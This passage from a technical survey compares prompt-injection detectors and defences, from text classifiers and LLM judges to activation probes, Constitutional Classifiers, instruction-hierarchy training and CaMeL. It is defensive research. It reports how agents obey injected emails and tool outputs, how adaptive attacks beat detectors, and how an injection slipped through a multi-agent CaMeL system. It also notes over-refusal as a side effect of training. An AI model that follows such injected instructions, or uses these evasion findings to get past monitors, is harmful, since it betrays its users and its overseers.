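| Protect AI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
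| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Li and Liu's detector | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The clearest evidence of a trigger-word problem comes from Protect AI's detector, which flagged three times as many texts in NotInject as among ordinary prompts. Prompt Guard 1 did worse on NotInject, but it also flagged nearly three quarters of ordinary prompts, so trigger words can explain only part of its result. Li and Liu describe a score of 50% as random guessing, but every text in NotInject is benign, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 came close to a perfect score but missed more than 70% of the attacks.

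Makers of newer detectors still report false alarms triggered by surface keywords. Prismor, for example, lists them among the known weaknesses of its *gemma4 prompt injection classifier*, along with missed injections inside otherwise normal reviews and emails.

### Training PIGuard against false alarms

The last row of the table shows the detector that Li and Liu first called InjecGuard and now distribute as PIGuard. A different Liu compared fifteen detectors and found that InjecGuard and PIGuard had identical scores. Washington University in St. Louis, home to one of the labs behind the detector, says it was published at a leading computational linguistics conference in 2025.

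PIGuard uses the same kind of encoder as Protect AI's detectors. Li and Liu assembled 20 public data sets, containing about 61,000 benign texts and 15,000 injections. Injections in formats such as CSV files were rare in this collection, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more across 17 formats, including emails, tables, log files and web pages. With these additions, the share of attacks caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but false alarms on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. The additions made up less than 1% of the data. They probably had such a large effect because they were all attacks, so the classifier could treat features of those formats as signs of an attack.

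Li and Liu's remedy, "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", starts by running every token in the vocabulary through the trained classifier, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the classifier flags must be one it has wrongly learned to associate with injections. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 benign sentences that contain random combinations of these tokens. Li and Liu add the sentences to the training set and train a new classifier from scratch.

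False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly to 77.4%. When Li and Liu continued training the existing classifier instead of starting again, false alarms fell only to 31.9%. An older method for discouraging such shortcuts reduced false alarms to 13.3%, but the detector then caught only 65.5% of attacks.

NotInject is not a fully independent test of PIGuard's training, though. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test and the 1,000 training sentences in much the same way, putting one, two or three suspicious words in each sentence. The drop in flagged ordinary prompts, from 18.6% to 14.3%, was smaller but is better evidence that the method works more generally.

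The token check also can't detect a bias that depends on a combination of tokens or on the format of the whole text. Liu tested PIGuard on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The outputs contain records made up of field names and values. PIGuard flagged 20.0% of the benign outputs, but only 6.7% after Liu removed the field names, while the share of injections it caught hardly changed. PIGuard had apparently learned to associate ordinary data formatting with injections.

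### Detectors built for agents

Several detectors released in 2026 screen the inputs agents receive. They use newer encoders that accept longer texts, and some come with training data closer to real tool outputs. The sizes below are Liu's counts of all parameters, including embeddings.

| Detector | Year | Parameters | Window, tokens | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v1 and v2 | 2023, 2024 | 184M | 512 | Text |
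| Prompt Guard 1 | 2024 | 279M | 512 | Text in segments |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 184M | 512 | Text |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 2025 | 279M | 512 | Text in segments |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 2025 | 71M | 512 | Text in segments |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 308M | 2,048 | Text |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 308M | 2,048 | Text |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 68M | 1,024 | Text with role, trust and source tokens |

Wolf Defender's developers tried to remove shortcuts from the training data. According to Patronus Protect's *Model Card for Wolf-Defender*, they disguised some of the benign texts as well as some of the attacks with unusual characters, encodings, web-page tags or code comments. If only the attacks had contained encoded text, the classifier could have learned to flag all encoded text. They also planted injections at random positions in long documents and added benign examples that are easy to mistake for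 attacks, such as documentation about prompt injection.

Patronus Protect reports a false-positive rate of 3.9% for Wolf Defender and 42.3% for PIGuard across its evaluation sets. Without the company's own set, the gap is much smaller, at 3.6% for Wolf Defender and 20.1% for PIGuard. The company also lists NotInject files among its training sources, so a low false-positive rate on NotInject would be weak evidence of how Wolf Defender handles new text.

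Horizon-Labs built its training set from public sources and published the script that assembles it. Five of those sources contain injections planted in documents or tool responses. Liu searched these five for attacks from the three benchmarks in the fifteen-detector comparison and found no exact copies. Horizon-Labs's detector still did best on tool outputs from both agent benchmarks, which suggests that realistic training inputs helped.

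Not every recent classifier is suitable for detecting malicious instructions in emails, web pages and tool outputs. For example, *prompt guard oss small*, which has about 140 million parameters and a newer type of encoder, is not intended for this use, according to its developers.

Sheltron is the only detector in the table that takes information about where a text came from. The developer's code puts special tokens in front of the text to give its role, whether it is trusted, and its source, such as a user message or a tool result. If any of these tokens appear inside the text, the code replaces them with a token for unknown words, so an attacker can't forge a label. One of the classifier's 22 outputs is the overall attack score, and the other 21 cover the attack's channel, objective and technique, for example data exfiltration or authority impersonation. Sheltron reports that the detector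 caught 99.1% of attacks in its internal evaluation and 94.2% in a mixture of public data sets.

The source token has a large effect on false alarms. At the default threshold of 0.5, Sheltron flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's benign outputs when Liu gave their source as "other", but only 10.6% when Liu labelled them as tool results. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work, the same change of label cut the share of benign outputs flagged from 85.6% to 4.4%. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, the tool-result label raised the share of injections caught on τ-bench from 92.3% to 95.2% but lowered it on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1%. The token seems to shift the scores as a whole more than it helps the classifier separate attacks from harmless text.

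Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request, through an input that its developers hadn't documented for this purpose. Sheltron then ranked attacks above benign outputs more reliably on AgentDojo, with AUC rising from 0.86 to 0.91. But at a 1% FPR it caught only 9.0% of injections, down from 20.1%, and at the default threshold it flagged 69.7% of harmless τ-bench outputs. The classifier had probably never learned to use the request when judging a tool output.

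## Detectors that use a language model or its internal activations

A small classifier has to learn during training how to use the user's request, and Sheltron apparently never did. A developer can instead give a general language model the request and the suspect text in one prompt and ask whether the text contains an instruction the user didn't give. Other detectors run a model on the text and check how the model's behaviour or internal activations change. Most of these methods take more compute than a small text classifier, and several require access to the model's internals.

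### Judges

A judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text is an attack. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) places one between an agent and its tools. In the paper's example, a user asks a banking agent to pay the most recent transaction, and an attacker has planted a second instruction in the transaction history. The judge looks for text that conflicts with the user's task and copies out any injected passage, which ordinary code deletes before the agent reads the rest. The user can still get the task done, whereas a blocking filter would withhold the whole history.

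Because the judge's copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, the code searches for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them. This loose matching could also delete harmless text between the words.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on the 629 attack cases in AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 running the agent. They tried four static attacks and counted an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four succeeded.

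| Detector | Clean tool outputs flagged | Attacks missed | ASR | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor, o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |

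A model can evidently detect an injection that it would otherwise follow. GPT-4.1 was both the agent and one of the judges. It carried out more than half of the attackers' goals as an agent without a defence, but missed almost none of the attacks as a judge.

Smaller and older models did much worse. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of attacks. When Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions, it missed only 15.7%, but its false alarms rose from 0.1% to 11.2%. They also tried three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.6% of clean outputs when it answered directly and missed 75.7% of attacks when it reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.6% of attacks without reasoning and 15.8% with it. The 32-billion-parameter model, which is more than a hundred times the size of Protect AI's classifier, made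 almost no errors either way.

The wording of the prompt may matter for stronger models too. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o as a judge on AgentDojo, and the model missed at least a fifth of the attacks. This is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' report that newer models such as GPT-4o do equally well with different prompts. The two teams share three members but used different prompts and slightly different sets of attacks.

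AgentDojo is also older than some of the models used as judges, so they could have seen it in training. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each AgentDojo text and checked how closely its continuation matched the original. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to suggest memorisation.

A judge needs one language model call for every text it checks. Shi and colleagues call PromptArmor efficient because it needs no training, but they didn't measure its delay or price. The judge also reads the hostile text, so an attacker can address instructions to it as well as to the agent. When Shi and colleagues had a program rewrite attacks using feedback from the defended agent, 0.3% succeeded. However, the rewritten attacks succeeded only 37.0% of the time without a defence, so they were weaker than the original four attacks.

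### Arguing both sides

Wu and Maslowski (2025) tried to reduce false alarms with *CourtGuard*, which splits the judge's work between three model calls. One call generates an argument that the text is an injection, another generates an argument that it is benign, and the third gives a verdict based on both. Wu and Maslowski chose models small enough for a company to run on its own computers, and compared CourtGuard with a single judge using the same model.

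The attacks in the table below are a sample of 5,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to take over an email assistant. The benign texts are 330 sentences from NotInject, the set of harmless sentences that contain trigger words.

| Model | Attacks caught: single judge | Attacks caught: CourtGuard | Benign flagged: single judge | Benign flagged: CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
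| Gemma 3, 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Llama, CourtGuard flagged four percentage points fewer benign texts than the single judge but caught 45 points fewer attacks. Wu and Maslowski suggest that a single judge tends to assume an answer early, while CourtGuard must consider both possibilities. But raising a detector's threshold would also reduce both false alarms and detections. Because both systems return a verdict rather than a score, the test can't show whether the arguments improved the model's judgement or only made it less likely to flag anything. Wu and Maslowski also adjusted the prompts using Gemma and 19 examples, then used them unchanged with the other two models.

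A check can take several seconds on a local computer, although an application that doesn't change anything can start its main model at the same time. In these tests, CourtGuard received a single text without a separate user request, so it couldn't compare the text with what the user wanted, which is a judge's main advantage over a text classifier.

### A hidden test task

Known-answer detection doesn't require a model to give an opinion of the text. The software generates a secret string, such as seven random letters, and tells a language model to repeat it once while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the suspect text. If the model's output doesn't contain the string, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text. The rule is

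flag x if k is not in g(d ‖ x),

where x is the suspect text, k the secret string, d the instruction to repeat it, g the model used for detection and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The detector doesn't need the user's request.

The method works only if the detection model is easy to hijack. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with several ordinary models. Gemma 2 2B separated attacks from clean texts well, with an AUC of 0.98. Qwen3 8B did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50, because it repeated the string whether or not the text contained an injection.

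Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detection model to be more vulnerable to injection. Their training objective describes a game between the detector and a simulated attacker:

min over g of { mean over task pairs of max over x′ of [ −ℓ(k, g(d ‖ x′)) − α ℓ(y′, f(u ‖ x′)) ] + β · mean over clean x of ℓ(k, g(d ‖ x)) }

Here x′ is a text with an injection, f is the application's model, u is the application's instruction and y′ is the output the attacker wants. Each task pair consists of a legitimate task and an injected one. The loss ℓ(a, m) is small when model m is likely to output a.

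The inner maximum over x′ represents the attacker, who looks for a text that makes both losses small, so that the detection model still repeats the secret while the application's model carries out the injected task. The outer minimum represents the detector's training, which changes g so that it is less likely to repeat the secret after an attacked text. The last term keeps g repeating the secret after a clean text. The constants α and β balance these aims, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

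Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so they alternated between the two moves for three rounds. In each round, they took ten search steps to improve a string that joins the clean text to the injected task, then updated the detection model 500 times. The simulated attacker knew the secret, which makes it stronger than a real one. Training took about three hours on one GPU, which cost $0.90 to rent.

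Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, using each as both the legitimate and the injected task. Across 35,700 attacked texts, it missed at most 7% for any combination of attack and tasks, and it flagged at most 1% of clean texts for any task. A check took 1.6 seconds, while the application's own model took 15.3 seconds to answer. A smaller, one-billion-parameter detection model took 0.7 seconds and missed about 1% of attacks.

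DataSentinel did much worse on agents. In the AgentDojo test by Shi and colleagues, it flagged only 0.1% of clean tool outputs but missed 48.8% of attacks. Three of DataSentinel's developers were on that team, so a careless set-up seems an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues trained the detector only on summarisation tasks, which may have prepared it poorly for the records and tool instructions agents handle.

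The method also has trouble when the attacker wants a different answer to the same kind of task. For example, when the user's task and the attacker's were both to judge the sentiment of a text, DataSentinel missed 87% of adaptive attacks. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who know how known-answer detection works can reduce its detection rate to as little as 1.5% and achieve their goal up to 88% of the time.

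### Running the agent again without the user's request

MELON, the detector from Zhu and colleagues, checks whether an agent's actions depend on what the user asked. Suppose the email assistant is summarising a user's mail and proposes to forward confidential messages to an outside address. MELON runs the assistant again on the same emails, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the assistant proposes this again, the instruction to forward the messages probably came from an email and not from the user, so MELON stops the assistant before it sends anything.

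To compare the runs, the software turns each proposed tool call into a short description and computes its embedding. It raises an alarm if any call in the real run has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any call in the second run. For some tools, the description leaves out details that could vary. An email's description, for example, includes the recipient but not the body.

The two runs may not reach the injected task at the same step, because the real agent often works on the user's request first. MELON therefore stores every call from the second run and compares each new call in the real run with all of them. It ignores the text of the agent's replies, which can differ even when both runs carry out the same attack. When Zhu and colleagues included the replies in the comparison, their strongest attack on GPT-4o succeeded 17.3% of the time, up from 1.0%.

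Without a defence, that attack succeeded 51.0% of the time. Averaged over four attacks, MELON reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 16.1% to 0.2%. MELON's second run roughly doubles the number of model calls and the cost of using the model. Running it in parallel with the first reduces the added delay, but the software also has to compute the embeddings.

If the agent ignores an injection, MELON lets it continue, because an attack raises an alarm only when the real run starts to carry it out. But an alarm ends the whole task. Under the strongest attack, the agent completed 32.9% of user tasks with MELON and 54.1% without a defence. With no attack, it completed 68.0% with MELON and 80.4% without a defence.

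MELON raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 benign tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Both runs then proposed the same calls, because the user's request added nothing to the outside instructions. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks, since the agent follows instructions that nobody has checked. But a company that wants its agent to work through users' to-do lists would have to turn MELON off for those tasks or accept the interruptions.

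MELON mainly misses attacks that don't need a tool, because it doesn't check the agent's written replies. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 successful attacks that MELON had missed, and in 73% of them the attacker's goal was to influence the reply, for example to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase. In the remaining cases, the two runs called different tools, or the real agent made up information or tools.

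Zhu and colleagues call the defence "provable" in the paper's title. The proof concerns a version that makes n extra runs with different neutral requests and averages their similarity to the real run. If the average similarity is expected to be μ and the threshold is θ, the chance of an error is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an expected similarity of 0.3 for benign tasks and 0.7 for attacks, the limit is about 0.03% (the paper gives 0.018%). This calculation assumes the runs make independent errors, but they would all use the same model on the same text, and an attack through a written reply would evade them all. A company would also have to pay for 100 extra runs.

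### Reading the change in a model's activations

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, detect injections from the activations of the model that is doing the user's task. Their detector, TaskTracker, records the activations twice, first after the model has read the user's request and then after it has also read the outside text. Both readings come from the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. If u is the user's request, x is the outside text and h_l is the list of activations at layer l, the change is

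Δ_l = h_l(u, x) − h_l(u).

An email that only provides information should change the activations in a different way from one that gives the model a new task. A linear probe turns the change into a score:

p = σ(w·Δ + b),

where Δ contains the changes from one or more layers, and σ, w and b have the same roles as in the last step of a text classifier. The language model itself stays the same.

Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthen the signal by asking the model to list the tasks it is about to carry out. The probe needs only the activations at the end of the prompt, so the model never writes the list, and the extra computation comes from processing the prompt. They also found that the method may work well without this request. An application needs to run the check only when new outside text arrives.

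For training, they inserted ordinary tasks and trivia questions into Wikipedia paragraphs, leaving out jailbreaks and malicious requests. The test set included both, along with other kinds of text and tasks. The probes had an AUC above 0.99 on all six language models they tried, better than both Prompt Guard and Microsoft's commercial detector. However, when Fomin (2026) tested a similar probe in *When Benchmarks Lie*, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the training data excluded the data set used for testing.

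TaskTracker aims to detect any instruction in the outside text that the model might follow, even a harmless one. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this correct because outside text should never control the model. A user who wants an agent to follow a document's instructions may disagree, and the same issue arises with MELON. TaskTracker requires access to the model's activations, which companies that use a model through someone else's service usually don't have.

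The probe's signal depends partly on how the model interprets the text. When Abdelnabi and colleagues added a strong warning to ignore any instructions in the text, the signal became much weaker. They also found that a question phrased as a direct instruction was more likely to trigger the detector than the same question appearing naturally in a paragraph.

### Predicting whether an injection would succeed

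BASIS, from Qin and colleagues in August 2026, uses two probes to distinguish injections the model would obey from those that are merely present. A detector that blocks every injection also blocks texts the model could have handled safely, such as a review containing an instruction the model would ignore.

Like AlignSentinel, BASIS reads attention weights. For each attention head, it adds up the attention that the last token of the prompt pays to the developer's instructions, S_ins, and to the data, S_data. It then calculates

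ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means the head draws mostly on the instructions, and a value near 0 means it draws mostly on the data. The values from all heads form the vector **ρ**, which both probes take as input:

p_exist = σ(w_e·**ρ** + b_e)

p_breach = σ(w_b·**ρ** + b_b)

BASIS scores each text with two probes and rejects it only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Qin and colleagues trained the first probe on clean and attacked texts. To train the second, they ran the model on each attack and recorded whether it obeyed. On Qwen3 8B, the first probe typically uses about ten attention heads and the second uses 100 to 300. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so the probes add very little computation, provided the software can read the attention weights.

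The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on sentiment classification, with 500 attacks against each prompt. The prompts differ in how clearly they tell the model to treat the data only as data.

| Developer's prompt | Attacks that fail without a detector | Share of those that BASIS rejects | Attacks that succeed despite BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 322 | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| With separate roles | 235 | 8.9% | 3.8% |
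| With delimiters | 457 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Strongest version | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across six models and four tasks, BASIS caught 93.2% of the attacks that would have succeeded and rejected 18.4% of those that would have failed. On translation, it rejected 30.7% of the failed attacks. Most ordinary detectors in the comparison rejected nearly all of them. With the strongest prompt, every attack failed even without BASIS, so the 0% success rate was due to the prompt.

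Using two probes adds little to these results. A single probe, trained to recognise successful attacks among all texts, caught 92.9% of the successful attacks and rejected 18.7% of the failed ones. Predicting whether an attack will succeed matters more, because the score for whether an injection is present poorly predicts whether it will work (AUC 0.71).

The second probe can also help developers choose a prompt. Qin and colleagues averaged its predictions over many attacks to give each prompt a robustness score, and the ranking almost exactly matched the measured success rates. Stronger prompts helped large models most. Qwen3 32B scored lowest of the six models with the basic prompt but highest with the strongest one.

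An injection that gets through is riskier for an agent than in this test, where each task required a single answer. An agent may keep the text in its context for many steps, so an instruction it ignores at first could still affect a later action. Attackers can also target BASIS itself. When Qin and colleagues let an automated search use the second probe's scores, 24% of the resulting attacks succeeded despite the defence, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks.

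### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to defend its own products against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first generation. The process starts with a "constitution", written rules listing the kinds of content the system should allow and block. The main concern was chemical weapons. For example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas.

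A language model uses these rules to write large numbers of example requests and answers in both categories. A model is also prompted to translate the examples and rewrite them in different styles, including those of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through. When the company changes its rules, it can generate new training data instead of waiting for people to collect and label it. Llama Guard also starts from written categories, but its first training set relied on labels from Meta's red team.

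Anthropic tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one. But this version refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that refused less often and used less compute, and tested it with 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier, stricter system, not this one. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels within a week, one of them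 with a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its main classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless alone but be dangerous in context. Running this classifier on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a smaller one screens everything first and passes on only suspicious exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues also use linear probes, which need little extra compute because they read activations the model has already produced, and combine the probes' scores with those of a separate classifier.

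The complete system uses one-fortieth as much compute as Anthropic's basic version of the new classifier. Because that baseline is not the 2025 system, the figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 23.7%. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, with about 198,000 attempts, Anthropic counted one high-risk vulnerability.

These results all come from Anthropic's own tests and cover a narrow range of dangerous subjects, for which the company could write detailed rules. Detecting prompt injection with the same method would require different rules and access to the user's request, because an email that tells an assistant to forward someone's messages breaks none of the existing rules.

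## Defences that do not depend on recognising the attack

A detector can only stop an attack it recognises. Other defences treat all text from outside as untrusted, whether or not it contains an attack. Some try to make the model ignore instructions in that text, through the prompt or training. Others are designed for cases where the model obeys an injection, and use ordinary code to limit what it can do next.

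### Marking the text and repeating the task

Spotlighting changes how outside text looks to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions from Microsoft. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so even the middle of a long document is marked. Encoding converts the text to a format such as base64, which a capable model can read directly. In each version, the system prompt explains the mark and includes an instruction never to obey commands in the marked text.

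Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents containing injections that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without a defence, more than half of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

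Google tried a version of datamarking for Gemini that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection, and would probably work less well in some other languages. Hines and colleagues instead attribute their results to the marks helping the model tell where the text came from. Both explanations could be right, since their datamarking leaves the words mostly intact.

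Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction the model reads is legitimate. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ASB, a benchmark of ten simulated agents, and found that it did little to stop attacks.

Both techniques add little overhead, but neither guarantees protection, because the model can still follow injected instructions. Spotlighting also conflicts with requests such as "do what Alice's email asks", since the system prompt forbids following instructions in the email.

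### Training the model to rank its instructions

Role tags in a prompt affect a model only as far as it has been trained to use them. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise system text over user text, and user text over tool text (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024).

Some of Wallace and colleagues' training examples contain compatible instructions. A language model writes a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts, which are placed at different levels of the hierarchy. The correct output satisfies all the parts. When instructions conflict, the correct output is usually what the model would have written without seeing the lower-ranked one. For web search, they trained another model to write injections that confused the first, inserted them into search results, and kept the original answer as the target. They treated all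 instructions on web pages as ones the model should ignore.

The trained model resisted jailbreaks better too, although the training data contained none. It also refused some harmless requests. In *IH-Challenge*, another OpenAI paper, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe such refusals as a shortcut that models can learn during this kind of training. They trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, generating new attacks during training, and raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

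*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined training with an interface that takes instructions and data separately, as Willison had wished for in 2022. Software joins the two with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't reproduce the real boundary. The attacker can still type something that looks like the boundary, so the model needs training as well.

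Half of StruQ's training examples are ordinary ones. In the other half, the examples that come with data have an instruction from another example added to it, about half the time after a fake reply to the original task. Examples without data stay as they were. In every case, the target y is the correct response to the legitimate instruction. If x is the complete input and π_θ is the model with weights θ, training minimises

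L = −log π_θ(y | x),

which falls as the model gives the correct response a higher probability. On Llama 7B, the success rate of fake replies with genuine delimiters fell from 96% to 0%, with almost no change in the quality of ordinary answers. Against attacks from a computer search that used the model's gradients, it fell only from 97% to 58%.

*SecAlign* (2024) adds a wrong response to each training example. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example in which the user asks for a recipe and the data contains the word "omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred response y_w is an omelette recipe, and the rejected response y_l is an answer about yoga. Training minimises the loss from direct preference optimisation,

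L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where π_ref is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. At the start the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the recipe becomes more likely, or the yoga answer less likely, than under the original model.

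Chen and colleagues found a serious side effect when they applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Their version, Meta-SecAlign, corrects it.

| Test | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo ASR | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| ASR of a gradient-based search, general tasks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

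SecAlign's ASR of 0% on AgentDojo means little, because the agent hardly did anything. SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's request, so the model returned an empty reply. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also takes the preferred and rejected responses from the original model instead of an older one.

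The rise to 84.5% came about because the training happened to remove faults in the original Llama model, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in loops. It doesn't show that the training makes agents more capable. In three other models, AgentDojo task completion fell by one or two percentage points after the training.

Training of this kind makes a model less likely to obey an injection, but does not rule it out. It relies on the application to label each text with the right role. Neither SecAlign nor Meta-SecAlign protects against jailbreaks. The model can still work on text that contains instructions. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, Meta-SecAlign did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. But the training also discourages an agent from following instructions in a document when the user wants it to.

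Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and note that adaptive attacks have beaten spotlighting, sandwiching and Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They argue that protection therefore has to come from outside the model.

### Planning before reading

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models, so that the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this idea. A planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A reading model processes untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and checks each tool call.

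Suppose a user asks the email assistant to find Bob's address in recent mail and tell him the meeting is at 3pm. The planning model might write the program below, adapted from a plan in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026).

```
emails = read_emails()
address = ask_reader("Extract Bob's address", emails)
send_email(to=address, body="Meeting at 3pm")
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the emails in a variable whose contents never reach the planning model. It tags every value with where the value came from and who may read it. On the second line, the reading model receives the emails and has to return an email address.

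One of the emails contains an instruction to forward confidential messages to an outsider. Even if the reading model tries to follow it, the model can't forward anything because it has no tool for doing so, and its output can't add a line to the program. The model could still return the attacker's address as Bob's.

Before running the third line, the interpreter calls a policy, a small Python function that checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The address is still tagged as coming from untrusted mail, so the policy can block the message. The attacker can't change the text of the message, because it came from the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a similar email task mathematically and likewise finds that an injection can't alter the subject or body, but the recipient stays untrusted.

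Bob's real address would have the same tag as the attacker's, so the policy would treat both the same way. The company has to block the message, accept the risk or ask the user to confirm the recipient.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, although it may affect which of the existing branches the program takes. The tags and the policies that people write determine what happens to the data. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent without tags sends private notes to an attacker because the reading model copied them into a reply that the plan was going to send anyway. With tags, the agent never sends the reply, but an attacker who can see the details of refused calls may still learn something about the notes.

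According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. Other tasks fit only with the user's help. An agent that adds meetings from incoming mail to a calendar acts on untrusted text, so CaMeL may have to ask for approval, and a user who gets many such requests may stop reading them. CaMeL also doesn't protect against a misleading summary, because a false statement doesn't require a tool call.

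The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. In the applicant database, they hid an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the agent responsible for sending messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to the outside address to its program.

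Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by passing untrusted values between agents separately from instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the fix. Attacks in ordinary tests seem to exploit the gap rarely, but one constructed attack is enough to disprove a guarantee. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, and such policies might have blocked the email.

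### Rules for tool calls

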